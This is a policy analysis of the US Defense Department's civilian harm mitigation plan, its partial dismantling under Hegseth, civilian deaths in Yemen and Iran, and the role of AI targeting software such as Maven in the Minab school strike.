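The Times then reported that a bombing in the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019 had killed dozens of civilians, and that the military had concealed it. A secret strike cell called Talon Anvil had ordered the attack. According to Khan, people who worked with the cell said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

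Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review, which found the strike lawful. In a memorandum to his commanders, the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022), he said he was disappointed that the first inquiry had missed deadlines, accepted gaps in its information and stayed open for many months. He worried that this had created a "perception" that the department did not take the deaths seriously. The memorandum does not mention the allegations about Talon Anvil's methods.

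By then Austin had ordered a wider reform. On 27 January 2022, forty days after Khan published her findings from the Pentagon's confidential files, he gave his officials 90 days to write an action plan, but they took 210. CIVIC (2022) noted that his order followed campaigners' calls for an urgent overhaul, and Airwars wrote that the press revelations had increased the pressure on the Biden administration. The Pentagon's press secretary, congratulating the Times on its Pulitzer Prize that May, said its reporting had reinforced the department's concerns and in some cases identified new ones.

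### What military experience contributed

His remark appears in *Civilian Harm* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Pentagon officials told the auditors that nine earlier studies had been fundamental to the plan. Four came from the armed forces: JCOA's 2013 paper, the 2018 review for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Said's investigation and the Army's review of Baghuz. Three came from the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and two from RAND.

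The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* is not on the list, but its findings reached the plan through Lewis's 2013 paper. The plan's objective on misidentification draws on that paper, so on this point the drafters sided with Lewis against the 2018 review.

GAO judged that the plan captured 61 of the 68 recommendations in the nine studies, but some of the matches are loose. The 2013 paper had recommended helping commanders, down to the lowest levels, to define hostile intent clearly. GAO matched this to an instruction that each command publish a policy on identifying targets, but the plan never mentions hostile intent or self-defence. Like the ISAF directives, it did not change the American definition of an imminent threat.

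The plan deliberately left out a recommendation from RAND and the 2018 review to estimate civilian deaths as a range, as outside groups do. A Joint Staff official objected that a single figure confirmed from military information was more accurate. That is true only if the military information is good, and in Mosul and Raqqa it had missed many deaths.

Officers from the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, also helped to draft the plan, so much of its content came from military experience. The drafters consulted Airwars, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC too. The scandals, rather than military experience, explain why the Pentagon acted in 2022. Nine years had passed since JCOA's paper, and reviewers had made the same recommendations many times before, as the political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept (2021).

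### How the plan works

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), published on 25 August, has 11 objectives and 133 actions. It contains no rule of its own restricting force, such as McChrystal's instructions to troops on when not to bomb a house. Instead, Austin created offices and procedures to help commanders make such decisions. According to a footnote, existing practice was not legally deficient and the law did not require any of the changes. The introduction includes a promise to "preserve decision space for commanders".

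The actions were due in four phases, one for each fiscal year: 26 by the end of September 2022, 73 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The first deadline came five weeks after the plan's release. Nine of the first 26 actions, each under a different objective, involved presenting Austin with the same document, the overdue policy that Congress had required. The total of 133 therefore makes the plan look somewhat larger than it was.

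Austin put a committee of senior officials in charge and had the Army set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Center was to start with 30 staff and grow to between 50 and 70. They would analyse harm across all commands, train specialists, send experts to headquarters that asked for help, and check whether old lessons were still being applied. The Center was meant to be permanent, unlike ISAF's tracking cell, which had closed when its war ended. The Center's first director was RAND's Michael McNerney, a critic of the old arrangements.

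The plan called for 166 posts at first, 86 of them in the eleven combatant commands. Central Command would get 16. Seven officers would make sure its headquarters considered civilian harm in plans and exercises, and one would do the same with allies. Two people would study the civilian environment, two would form a red team to challenge identifications, and four would assess reported harm.

"Civilian environment" means the people in an area and whatever their lives depend on, such as water and power. Each command would eventually have an intelligence analyst, an engineer, an urban planner and an expert on the population to advise on how a strike would affect the civilian environment. Intelligence databases would include the locations of aid organisations. The plan also called for future weapons that crews could abort after launch.

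The red team's task is to look for other explanations of what everyone else thinks they see. Said had recommended something similar, but only for urgent defensive strikes in cities. The plan extended it to the whole targeting process, which made sense because planned strikes in Mosul had also gone wrong. The plan also required each command to set out how certain its staff must be about a target, and the Joint Staff to standardise the words for degrees of certainty.

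When someone reported civilian harm, an assessment cell would decide whether it was "more likely than not" that an operation had caused it. Whoever led the assessment must not have taken part in the operation and had to consider information from outside the military. The cell would also look for the causes of the harm and pass on what it found. This addressed a RAND complaint, quoted in Coffee or Die, that even people involved in an incident often never saw the investigation's results.

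All this information would go into one database for the whole department, replacing scattered files that McNerney had called "a hot mess". It would also hold data on operations in which nobody had yet reported harm. Analysts could then calculate how often a type of strike hurt civilians, which they could not do with the tracking cell's spreadsheet of incidents.

The plan gave commanders several ways to respond to victims, including an apology, money, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded bombs, and a memorial. They were to consult the family where possible. The existing payments expressed condolence and were not compensation, though the plan left open the option of asking Congress for wider powers.

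Two further objectives dealt with allies and partners. Officials would assess how well a partner protected civilians and could attach conditions to American help. The plan also applied to operations with non-state forces such as the SDF.

### The Kabul strike under the plan

If the plan had been fully in force on 29 August 2021, it could first have helped prevent the error at 9:35 a.m., when Ahmadi reached his office. The strike cell could have found an innocent explanation for his movements in a current database of aid organisations, more than seven hours before the missile strike. But someone would have had to keep the database up to date while the Afghan government was collapsing, and the cell might still have suspected that an attacker was using the office as cover.

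A red team could have challenged the interpretation of the bag, the jugs and the loading of the car. Said imagined someone in the strike cell pointing out that the activity "could be nefarious" but "could also be very benign". But two initial posts at Central Command would have been too few to keep a trained sceptic on duty in every strike cell, and the plan gave red teams no power to stop a strike. Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing this strike, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

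The new identification policy might have made less difference. Officers fired under self-defence rules that required "reasonable certainty". McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to meet a higher standard because they would not be self-defence. The plan set no minimum level of certainty, so a command could have kept "reasonable certainty" as the standard for striking a car it believed was about to be used in an attack.

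Two minutes before the launch, a child was visible in the video. Nobody in the cell noticed, and Said stressed that this was "100% not obvious". Support teams elsewhere could reach the cell only through a chat system. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* discusses reports that the CIA saw signs of children but did not pass them on in time. The plan called for better links between everyone involved in a strike, which could have helped if an analyst had spotted the child. A weapon that could be diverted in flight might have given the crew a few more seconds to act, as the British Harrier pilot had in Afghanistan.

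Under the plan, an assessment cell would have had to examine the deaths independently after the strike and consider what neighbours and reporters found. It would probably have corrected the record sooner. But senior officials had vouched for the strike despite analysts' early doubts, and the plan did not require generals to wait for an assessment before speaking.

Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues wanted to leave Afghanistan. About a year after the strike, the United States had relocated only 11 of the 144 people it had promised to help, according to a lawyer for them cited in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The plan offered little remedy because the Pentagon needed other departments to resettle them.

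### A permanent policy and two laws

On 21 December 2023, Austin approved DoD Instruction 3000.17, the policy that Congress had asked for in a law passed more than five years earlier. Officials had suspended work on it while they wrote the plan, so that the two would match. The 52-page instruction has no final phase, unlike the plan, and assigns lasting duties to the Pentagon's offices, the armed services and the combatant commands. Benjamin (2023) notes in *Pentagon Releases Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* that it also orders the military to look for ways to improve its weapons and its forces' view of the battlefield.

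The instruction defines civilian harm as casualties and damage to civilian objects. Commanders should also consider, "to the extent practicable", other effects on the services people depend on, but not "mere inconveniences". Joint Staff officials said the difficulty was confining the definition to an operation's direct effects. The instruction therefore protects a hospital less from a strike that kills nobody but cuts off its electricity than from one that hits the building.

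Accounts of the policy's origins differ. The Pentagon news story *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*, published by the U.S. Air Force, traces it to McChrystal's arrival in Afghanistan in 2009. Military Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) traces it to the 2021 reviews of mistaken strikes in Syria. The first account explains where many of the ideas came from, but neither mentions the 2018 law that required a policy.

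A second law, part of the authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, requires the secretary of defense to establish and operate the Center. The Army set it up in March 2023, by the law's deadline. Under the two laws, a secretary may rewrite the instruction but must have a policy, and needs Congress's consent to abolish the Center. The plan itself was only a secretary's order, so a later secretary could withdraw it.

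### What critics found missing

Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) welcomed the plan as the department's first attempt at a comprehensive policy on civilian harm, but warned that it would need focused attention from the military. A month before the plan was published, InterAction (2022) had recommended a stronger Center, whose staff would oversee policy on civilian harm and see all the government's intelligence on the subject, including the CIA's. Austin instead made the Center responsible for research, training and advice, and left oversight to a committee of the department's own leaders. The Center could warn commanders that their strikes kept hitting the wrong people but had no power to require changes.

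GAO's auditors objected mainly that the plan listed tasks without defining success. Some officials told them that they did not know what result the plan was meant to achieve, and others could not see how the plan applied to cyber or space operations. The Pentagon rejected a recommendation to set performance goals. The number of civilian deaths would have been a poor target by itself, since it also depends on how much fighting there is. But without any measure, an office could complete every task and still not know whether it had made civilians safer.

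Others doubted that better procedures were enough without personal accountability. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. Its press secretary blamed "a breakdown in process" and said the case for holding individuals accountable was not strong enough, according to PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. The plan asked commands for guidance on possible penalties but did not require penalties. One reason for caution about penalties is that soldiers in Afghanistan had told investigators less when they feared a reprimand.

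The plan's 133 actions also did not include reopening old cases, although Khan had shown that officials dismissed some of them hastily. Families in Mosul and Raqqa whose claims the coalition had rejected could submit new information, but nobody had to look at their cases again.

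## How far was the plan carried out, and who defended it?

The Pentagon had until the end of September 2025 to finish the action plan. By then, it had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives and was losing most of the people it had hired for the work. The DoD Office of Inspector General observed the work being set up and then dismantled. It began its evaluation in October 2024, three months before President Trump returned to office, and published it in May 2026.

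### What existed by February 2025

The inspectors judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partially completed four, although an appendix to their report lists six as mostly complete and five as partially complete. The standard for "mostly complete" was low. An action met it if more than half of the offices responsible had finished or were on course to finish by the deadline, and an objective met it if more than half of its actions did. If every action involved the same number of offices, an objective could qualify with little more than a quarter (½ × ½) of its individual tasks finished or on course.

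Still, the department had done a good deal. The Joint Staff revised eight doctrine manuals in 2024. The Army reopened a school for red teams. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment. The Center of Excellence trained 212 people from the combatant commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

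The commands were further behind. Five of the ten the inspectors examined had drafted their own policies, and only three could show they had begun adding information about civilian life to their war plans. Most had set up cells to assess reported harm, but few had practised using them.

The Joint Staff had standardised the terms for degrees of certainty about a target, as the plan asked, but only in doctrine, which is advisory. The inspectors thought this might not be enough because nobody had set how certain an officer must be before a strike. The Joint Staff replied, correctly, that the plan's wording did not require this, so the gap was in the plan itself.

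### Delays before the change of government

Some of the delay was unrelated to Hegseth. At least 14 offices struggled to hire qualified people, partly because civilian hiring was slow and the personnel system had no codes for skills such as red teaming. One late task then held up others. The commands were supposed to assess how well their allies protected civilians, but the Pentagon's policy office did not finish the standards for those assessments until October 2024, a year after the first assessments were due.

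The committee of senior officials in charge of the plan met seven times in two years. It did not name the office responsible for each action until December 2024, and some entries listed only "combatant commands", which was already in the plan. It tracked progress through a system in which offices reported on their own progress, and an official in the policy office called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff insisted that it had checked the commands' reports. The inspectors could not verify this because the policy office refused them access to the tracking system and would not let them observe a committee meeting.

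In February 2025 the inspectors already considered ten of the 133 actions unlikely to be finished on time, but work on most of the plan was continuing.

### What the commanders told Hegseth

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, polled the combatant commanders soon after he took office. He gave them three options, and two commands rejected all three. Current and former officials said he had expected the commanders to share his view that civilian-protection work was "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". This account comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, carried by Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

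| Answer | Commands |
|---|---|
| Cut 65 percent of the staff but keep the programme operating | Nine |
| Keep only a small central office in Washington | None |
| Eliminate the programme | None |
| Refuse all three options and ask to keep the full programme | Two |

Nine commands accepted a cut of about two-thirds, though this was the smallest cut offered and the poll had no option to leave the programme unchanged. Megan Rose, one of the reporters, therefore slightly overstated the commanders' opposition when she told NPR that all of them had rebuffed cuts (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*).

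Central Command, which must have been among the nine, also pressed to keep all 16 of its posts. It said it needed at least nine people to function, and a 65 percent cut applied evenly would have left it with about six. Its leaders argued that the work had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and that cutting it would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The warning about misidentification matched Lewis's findings from Afghanistan.

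An officer writing to Hegseth had an obvious reason to argue in terms of lethality, and Central Command published no figures to support its argument. The plan had no performance goals, so its defenders could offer a sceptical secretary little beyond their professional judgement.

That judgement came partly from senior officers directly involved in combat operations. General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, was among those who appealed to Hegseth. But experience of harming civilians cannot explain all of the support, because the two commands that refused any cut oversee nuclear weapons and cyber operations, and most combatant commands had not carried out strikes recently.

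Other officers defended the work in public. Hunke, who manages CIVIC's programme on the United States, collected their statements in mid-2025. Retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, warned that civilian casualties could undermine a mission. Matthew Isler, who had investigated the al-Jadida strike, called effectiveness and limiting civilian harm "two sides of the same coin". Nine veterans' and military family organisations wrote to Hegseth asking him to keep the Pentagon's programme.

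Several of the statements came from nominees at confirmation hearings, who had little to lose by agreeing with a senator. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote during his confirmation that reducing civilian harm was in the national interest and morally right, but later resisted the inspectors' call for a plan to comply with the law. The commanders' poll answers are better evidence of what they believed, because the answers were private and went against what their superior wanted to hear.

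### The case against the programme

The Army disagreed with the commands. In a February 2025 memo, its acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. The Army had an institutional interest in repeal, because it hosted the Center and wanted to be relieved of it. But the claim of redundancy had some basis, since Central Command had issued a civilian casualty policy in 2016 and a uniform procedure for assessing allegations in 2018.

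But both preceded the 2021 Kabul strike and did not prevent it. Inspectors had also found in May 2021 that Central Command and its subordinates applied their requirements inconsistently. The Joint Staff sided with the commanders against the Army.

Hegseth's objection was broader. He told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Fadel and Bowman report that he had long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats tied soldiers' hands. Troops in Afghanistan made a similar complaint in 2010, some with good reason.

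But the action plan contained no rules of engagement, so cutting an analyst who mapped schools and water plants did not free soldiers from any rule. Hegseth could more fairly argue that every extra check takes time, and that a target may escape while a red team argues about it. Central Command would have suffered from such delays, and it still wanted the staff.

### A programme cut without a decision

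In February 2025 the Army and the acting head of policy each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate the Center or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the permanent policy, Instruction 3000.17. On 29 May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the programme's funding and posts. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the proposals.

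Officials did not wait for one. One command had largely given up its staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The senior committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database and the red team instructors.

Defense One gives the figures below for the whole programme and for Central Command, and The Intercept gives those for the Center.

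| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | 40 people | 9 people |
| Central Command | 16 people | 1 person |

Counts of the original workforce vary. CIVIC found that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people by the end of 2024, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, a Just Security article by a CIVIC staff member. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, put Central Command's earlier team at ten, perhaps because some posts were vacant. In all the accounts, the great majority of the staff went.

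The inspectors wrote that the database had been on track for its first use on 1 October 2025, but that testers had found it unusable, with serious problems in handling data. Its loss was therefore smaller than it first appears, though the Center was counting on it for three of its nine legal duties and nothing replaced it. The Center confirmed in its own annual report, quoted by The Intercept, that work on a common store of harm data had stalled.

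In July 2025 the inspectors changed their rating of all 11 objectives to "at risk". One office having stopped work was enough for that rating, so it is as coarse a measure as the earlier one, and the staff numbers are a better measure of the damage.

Commanders' support had mattered more in Afghanistan, because an ISAF commander could sign a directive on his own authority. The plan depended on posts, software and training that Washington paid for, so officials there could stop most of it even if every combatant commander objected. Field experience had helped produce the restraint and persuaded senior officers of its value, but it did not give them the power to keep the staff.

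The Center and Instruction 3000.17, which Congress had written into law, lasted better. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, reported that it had continued to operate the Center within the Army throughout fiscal year 2025. The instruction also remained in force. But nine staff with a 52-page policy could not do the work the plan had assigned to nearly 200 people. Wes Bryant, who lost his job as the Center's chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had kept "a thread of the program" mainly so it could claim to be following the law.

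### The civilian deaths of 2025

The first major campaign under Hegseth was Operation Rough Rider, 52 days of air and naval strikes against the Houthi government in Yemen in the spring of 2025. Hegseth called it a "clear, limited mission executed with ruthlessness, full stop". Defense One reports that the campaign killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's annual count, and that two strikes caused most of the deaths.

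The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in all its operations in 2025 was also 153, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excluded everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which the administration said were carrying drugs.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen, about one and a half times the official number. Its count for Mosul had been more than three times the coalition's. The Pentagon therefore acknowledged a larger share of the reported deaths in Yemen than in Mosul, even while cutting the staff who assessed them. But so many of the dead in Yemen were killed in two strikes that the difference may be due more to how hard those strikes were to overlook than to the quality of the assessments.

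No published investigation has traced a particular death to a post lost in the cuts. But in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the plan's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the following year. They knew the programme well, but some had worked for it.

The timing of the Yemen campaign complicates the claim that staff cuts led to more civilian deaths there. The Center still had 40 people in January 2025 and shrank to nine by the end of the year, so the campaign took place while the cuts were under way. Allam's sources said the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets. Either change could have led to more civilian deaths even if the Center had kept every analyst.

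The plan also gave its specialists no power to stop a strike. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have ignored even a fully staffed Center. A link between the staff cuts and civilian harm is more plausible in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, because most of the staff had gone by then. But Fadel and Bowman say only that there "could be" a connection between the cuts and the strike on a school in the town of Minab on the war's first day.

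The effect on the military's ability to find out whom it has harmed is much better documented. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to handle it. The Pentagon directed Airwars to the Center instead. In May, Cooper told senators that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing them and found that only Minab matched an American strike.

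Cooper may have been right, because Israel was also bombing Iran. But the Pentagon's policy required his command to assess the reports, and a weekend was very little time to do that. The speed recalls the hasty dismissals that Khan had found in the files on Mosul. The military studied the Yemen campaign for lessons but kept the study classified. A defence official said the Center had been "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves.

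### Objections in Congress

The inspectors concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security goes further and states that the Pentagon is violating the law. It also questions the political independence of the inspectors' office, whose previous head the administration dismissed. If the office's new leaders did favour the administration, the inspectors' criticism of the cuts is more credible.

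The inspectors asked for a plan to ensure that the department met its legal duties. Colby replied in December 2025 that no plan was necessary. He argued that the department had appointed the senior official the law required and that the Center still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and the Center to do specific work. The inspectors' reading is more natural, since otherwise the department could satisfy the law with a single employee who had no work to do.

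Fourteen senators urged Hegseth in May 2025 to keep the programme. A year later, on the day the inspectors' report came out, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In a July 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Democratic lawmakers asked how many people still did the work and why Colby's office had denied the inspectors documents and access.

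They also asked what had happened to the $11.6 million that Congress had provided for 2026. The budget labelled it "conflict operations analysis", but lawmakers had told the Pentagon to spend it on reducing civilian harm. In 2024 the Pentagon had estimated that it would need $72.8 million a year, about six times as much. Those who wrote the letter could demand answers but, like the commanders, could not hire anyone.

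### The proposal to restore 70 posts

In April 2026, four months after refusing the inspectors' request, Colby sent Hegseth a memo with a single proposal, to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff. That was 35 percent of its former size, the share nine commands had chosen to keep in the poll a year earlier. All the regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, which had supported it. The commanders endorsed the proposal, and one defence official said the programme would be "dead" without them.

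By then, the strikes in Yemen and Iran had also drawn criticism abroad and questions in Congress, so the commanders' support alone does not explain the reversal. According to Defense One, Colby wrote that the smaller staff would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. These all come after a strike, whereas Central Command had argued mainly that the staff helped it avoid hitting the wrong target.

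Hegseth had not approved the proposal by the end of August, according to Fadel and Bowman, and no approval had been publicly reported by early December. In September, NATO hosted a multinational meeting on protecting civilians, part of an effort the United States had helped to found. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended.

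CIVIC wanted Congress to use the annual defence legislation for 2027 to require a civilian harm official in every operational command and to reserve money for the work. The House passed its version of the authorisation bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was dated 8 December and had not yet become law.

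An authorisation act sets policy and spending limits, but separate appropriations provide the money. Stopgap funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 appears to include no dedicated money for the programme, so even if Hegseth approves the 70 posts, they will still need funding.

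## What do machines already do in choosing targets and reviewing harm?

While the Pentagon was losing the staff who worked on civilian harm, it was giving software a larger role in choosing targets. Its main program is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven is an automated targeting system, meaning software that finds, ranks or selects targets, whether or not a person approves each strike. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help. American missiles also destroyed a primary school on the morning of 28 February.

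### From finding a target to checking the damage

Maven merges intelligence from many sources and can label objects in pictures automatically. Analysts check the labels and maintain the databases that record what each site is. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and they measure only whether the software recognises an object in a picture. It can recognise a building correctly even if the record of the building's use is ten years out of date.

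Staff then estimate the harm to civilians. The Center of Excellence used Maven to develop a tool that gives field headquarters a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and a defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". By the time a commander has to approve strikes, the software has already helped sort the targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. A crew then launches the weapon at coordinates from the earlier steps.

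After a strike, analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

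A person can therefore approve every strike and still see only the evidence that software shows them. How much that matters depends partly on how long the person has to look. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, told The National in *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

The Lavender system, used by the Israeli army in Gaza, dealt with people instead of sites. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an internal check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure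 the target was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

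Maven falls outside that definition as long as a person decides whether to fire. Software could therefore propose every target in a campaign without counting as an autonomous weapon. The 2026 policy changes that O'Connor and others describe encouraged this use. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. His deputy, Steve Feinberg, later made Maven a formal Pentagon programme and told all the armed services to adopt it by September, according to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*.

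### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, on land that was once part of the compound. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and satellite pictures show a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's website and years of other online activity. The school taught boys as well as girls, with the boys on the ground floor and the girls upstairs.

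When the war began, teachers dismissed the classes and phoned parents, many of whom had half an hour or less to collect their children. The first missile hit at about 11:20, and a teacher who survived said the second came within a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too. Airwars (2026) gathered these accounts from Iranian and foreign reports. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also struck 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

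| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports it | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International, March 2026 | 168 | More than 100 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168 after further investigation, and his figure includes a six-month-old fetus. The highest toll in the table probably comes from mistaking that earlier total for the number of children. Airwars has a name for each of the 157 dead it counted. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council gave the same numbers as Airwars, so the mission may not have counted independently. The later tolls differ by only one death.

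### How an old record became a target

By 11 March military investigators had provisionally concluded that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN about an inquiry the Pentagon has not published. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which some intelligence analysts had noticed the walls and the playground, but nobody had recorded the change in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended the site as a target, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

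The Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. This is a plausible defence for a program that correctly read a wrong entry. But Palantir or the Pentagon had to decide whether a ten-year-old entry should rank as high as a fresh one, and how easily a user could dismiss an alert. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily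 cause "outsized problems" when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations.

Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). General Petraeus, now retired, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. His 2010 directive in Afghanistan would have required that person to determine that no civilians were present, but someone relying on the database could have sincerely concluded this and been wrong.

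The length of the target list probably mattered more than the speed of the campaign, because somebody had to check each old entry. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff can prepare a strike on a building long before they carry it out, and the school had been separate for a decade. If a check took an hour, 125 analysts could have gone through 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. That would have been a large but possible effort, which supports the argument in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

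According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the compound had hit the school by accident. This does not contradict the reports about the database, since a crew can aim at a building deliberately without knowing that it is a school.

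### What the Pentagon has not released

An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, but the command did not release it. An American official told Cohen that it needed more work because the failures went back years. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had postponed publication until after the 3 November congressional elections. O'Connor found it still unpublished on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. By comparison, General Callan finished the second inquiry into Azizabad in less than a month.

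The public therefore does not know who approved the strike, what that person saw on the screen, or how many other entries in the database were equally old.

People inside the military may not know either. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. The official said the independent inquiry replaced it, but Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together and that leaders feared another embarrassing finding. A year earlier the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and its director later lost his job. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what its personnel had told investigators, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use those interviews to avoid the same mistake.

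### An AI assistant for the remaining staff

The Center of Excellence, down to nine people, has built a prototype AI assistant. According to The Intercept, the center loaded its data into AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses, so that headquarters staff could quickly analyse the civilian environment during operations. In one Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. Several other Army units have asked for it.

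The assistant seems meant mainly for use before a strike. That work is useful, and a staff this small cannot do much of it by hand. But the 97 percent figure measures only speed, and no published figure shows whether the faster assessments were as accurate.

At Minab, the result would have depended on which sources the assistant could read. It might have found the school's site on the web within seconds, but a search of the main targeting database would have returned a Revolutionary Guard facility just as quickly.

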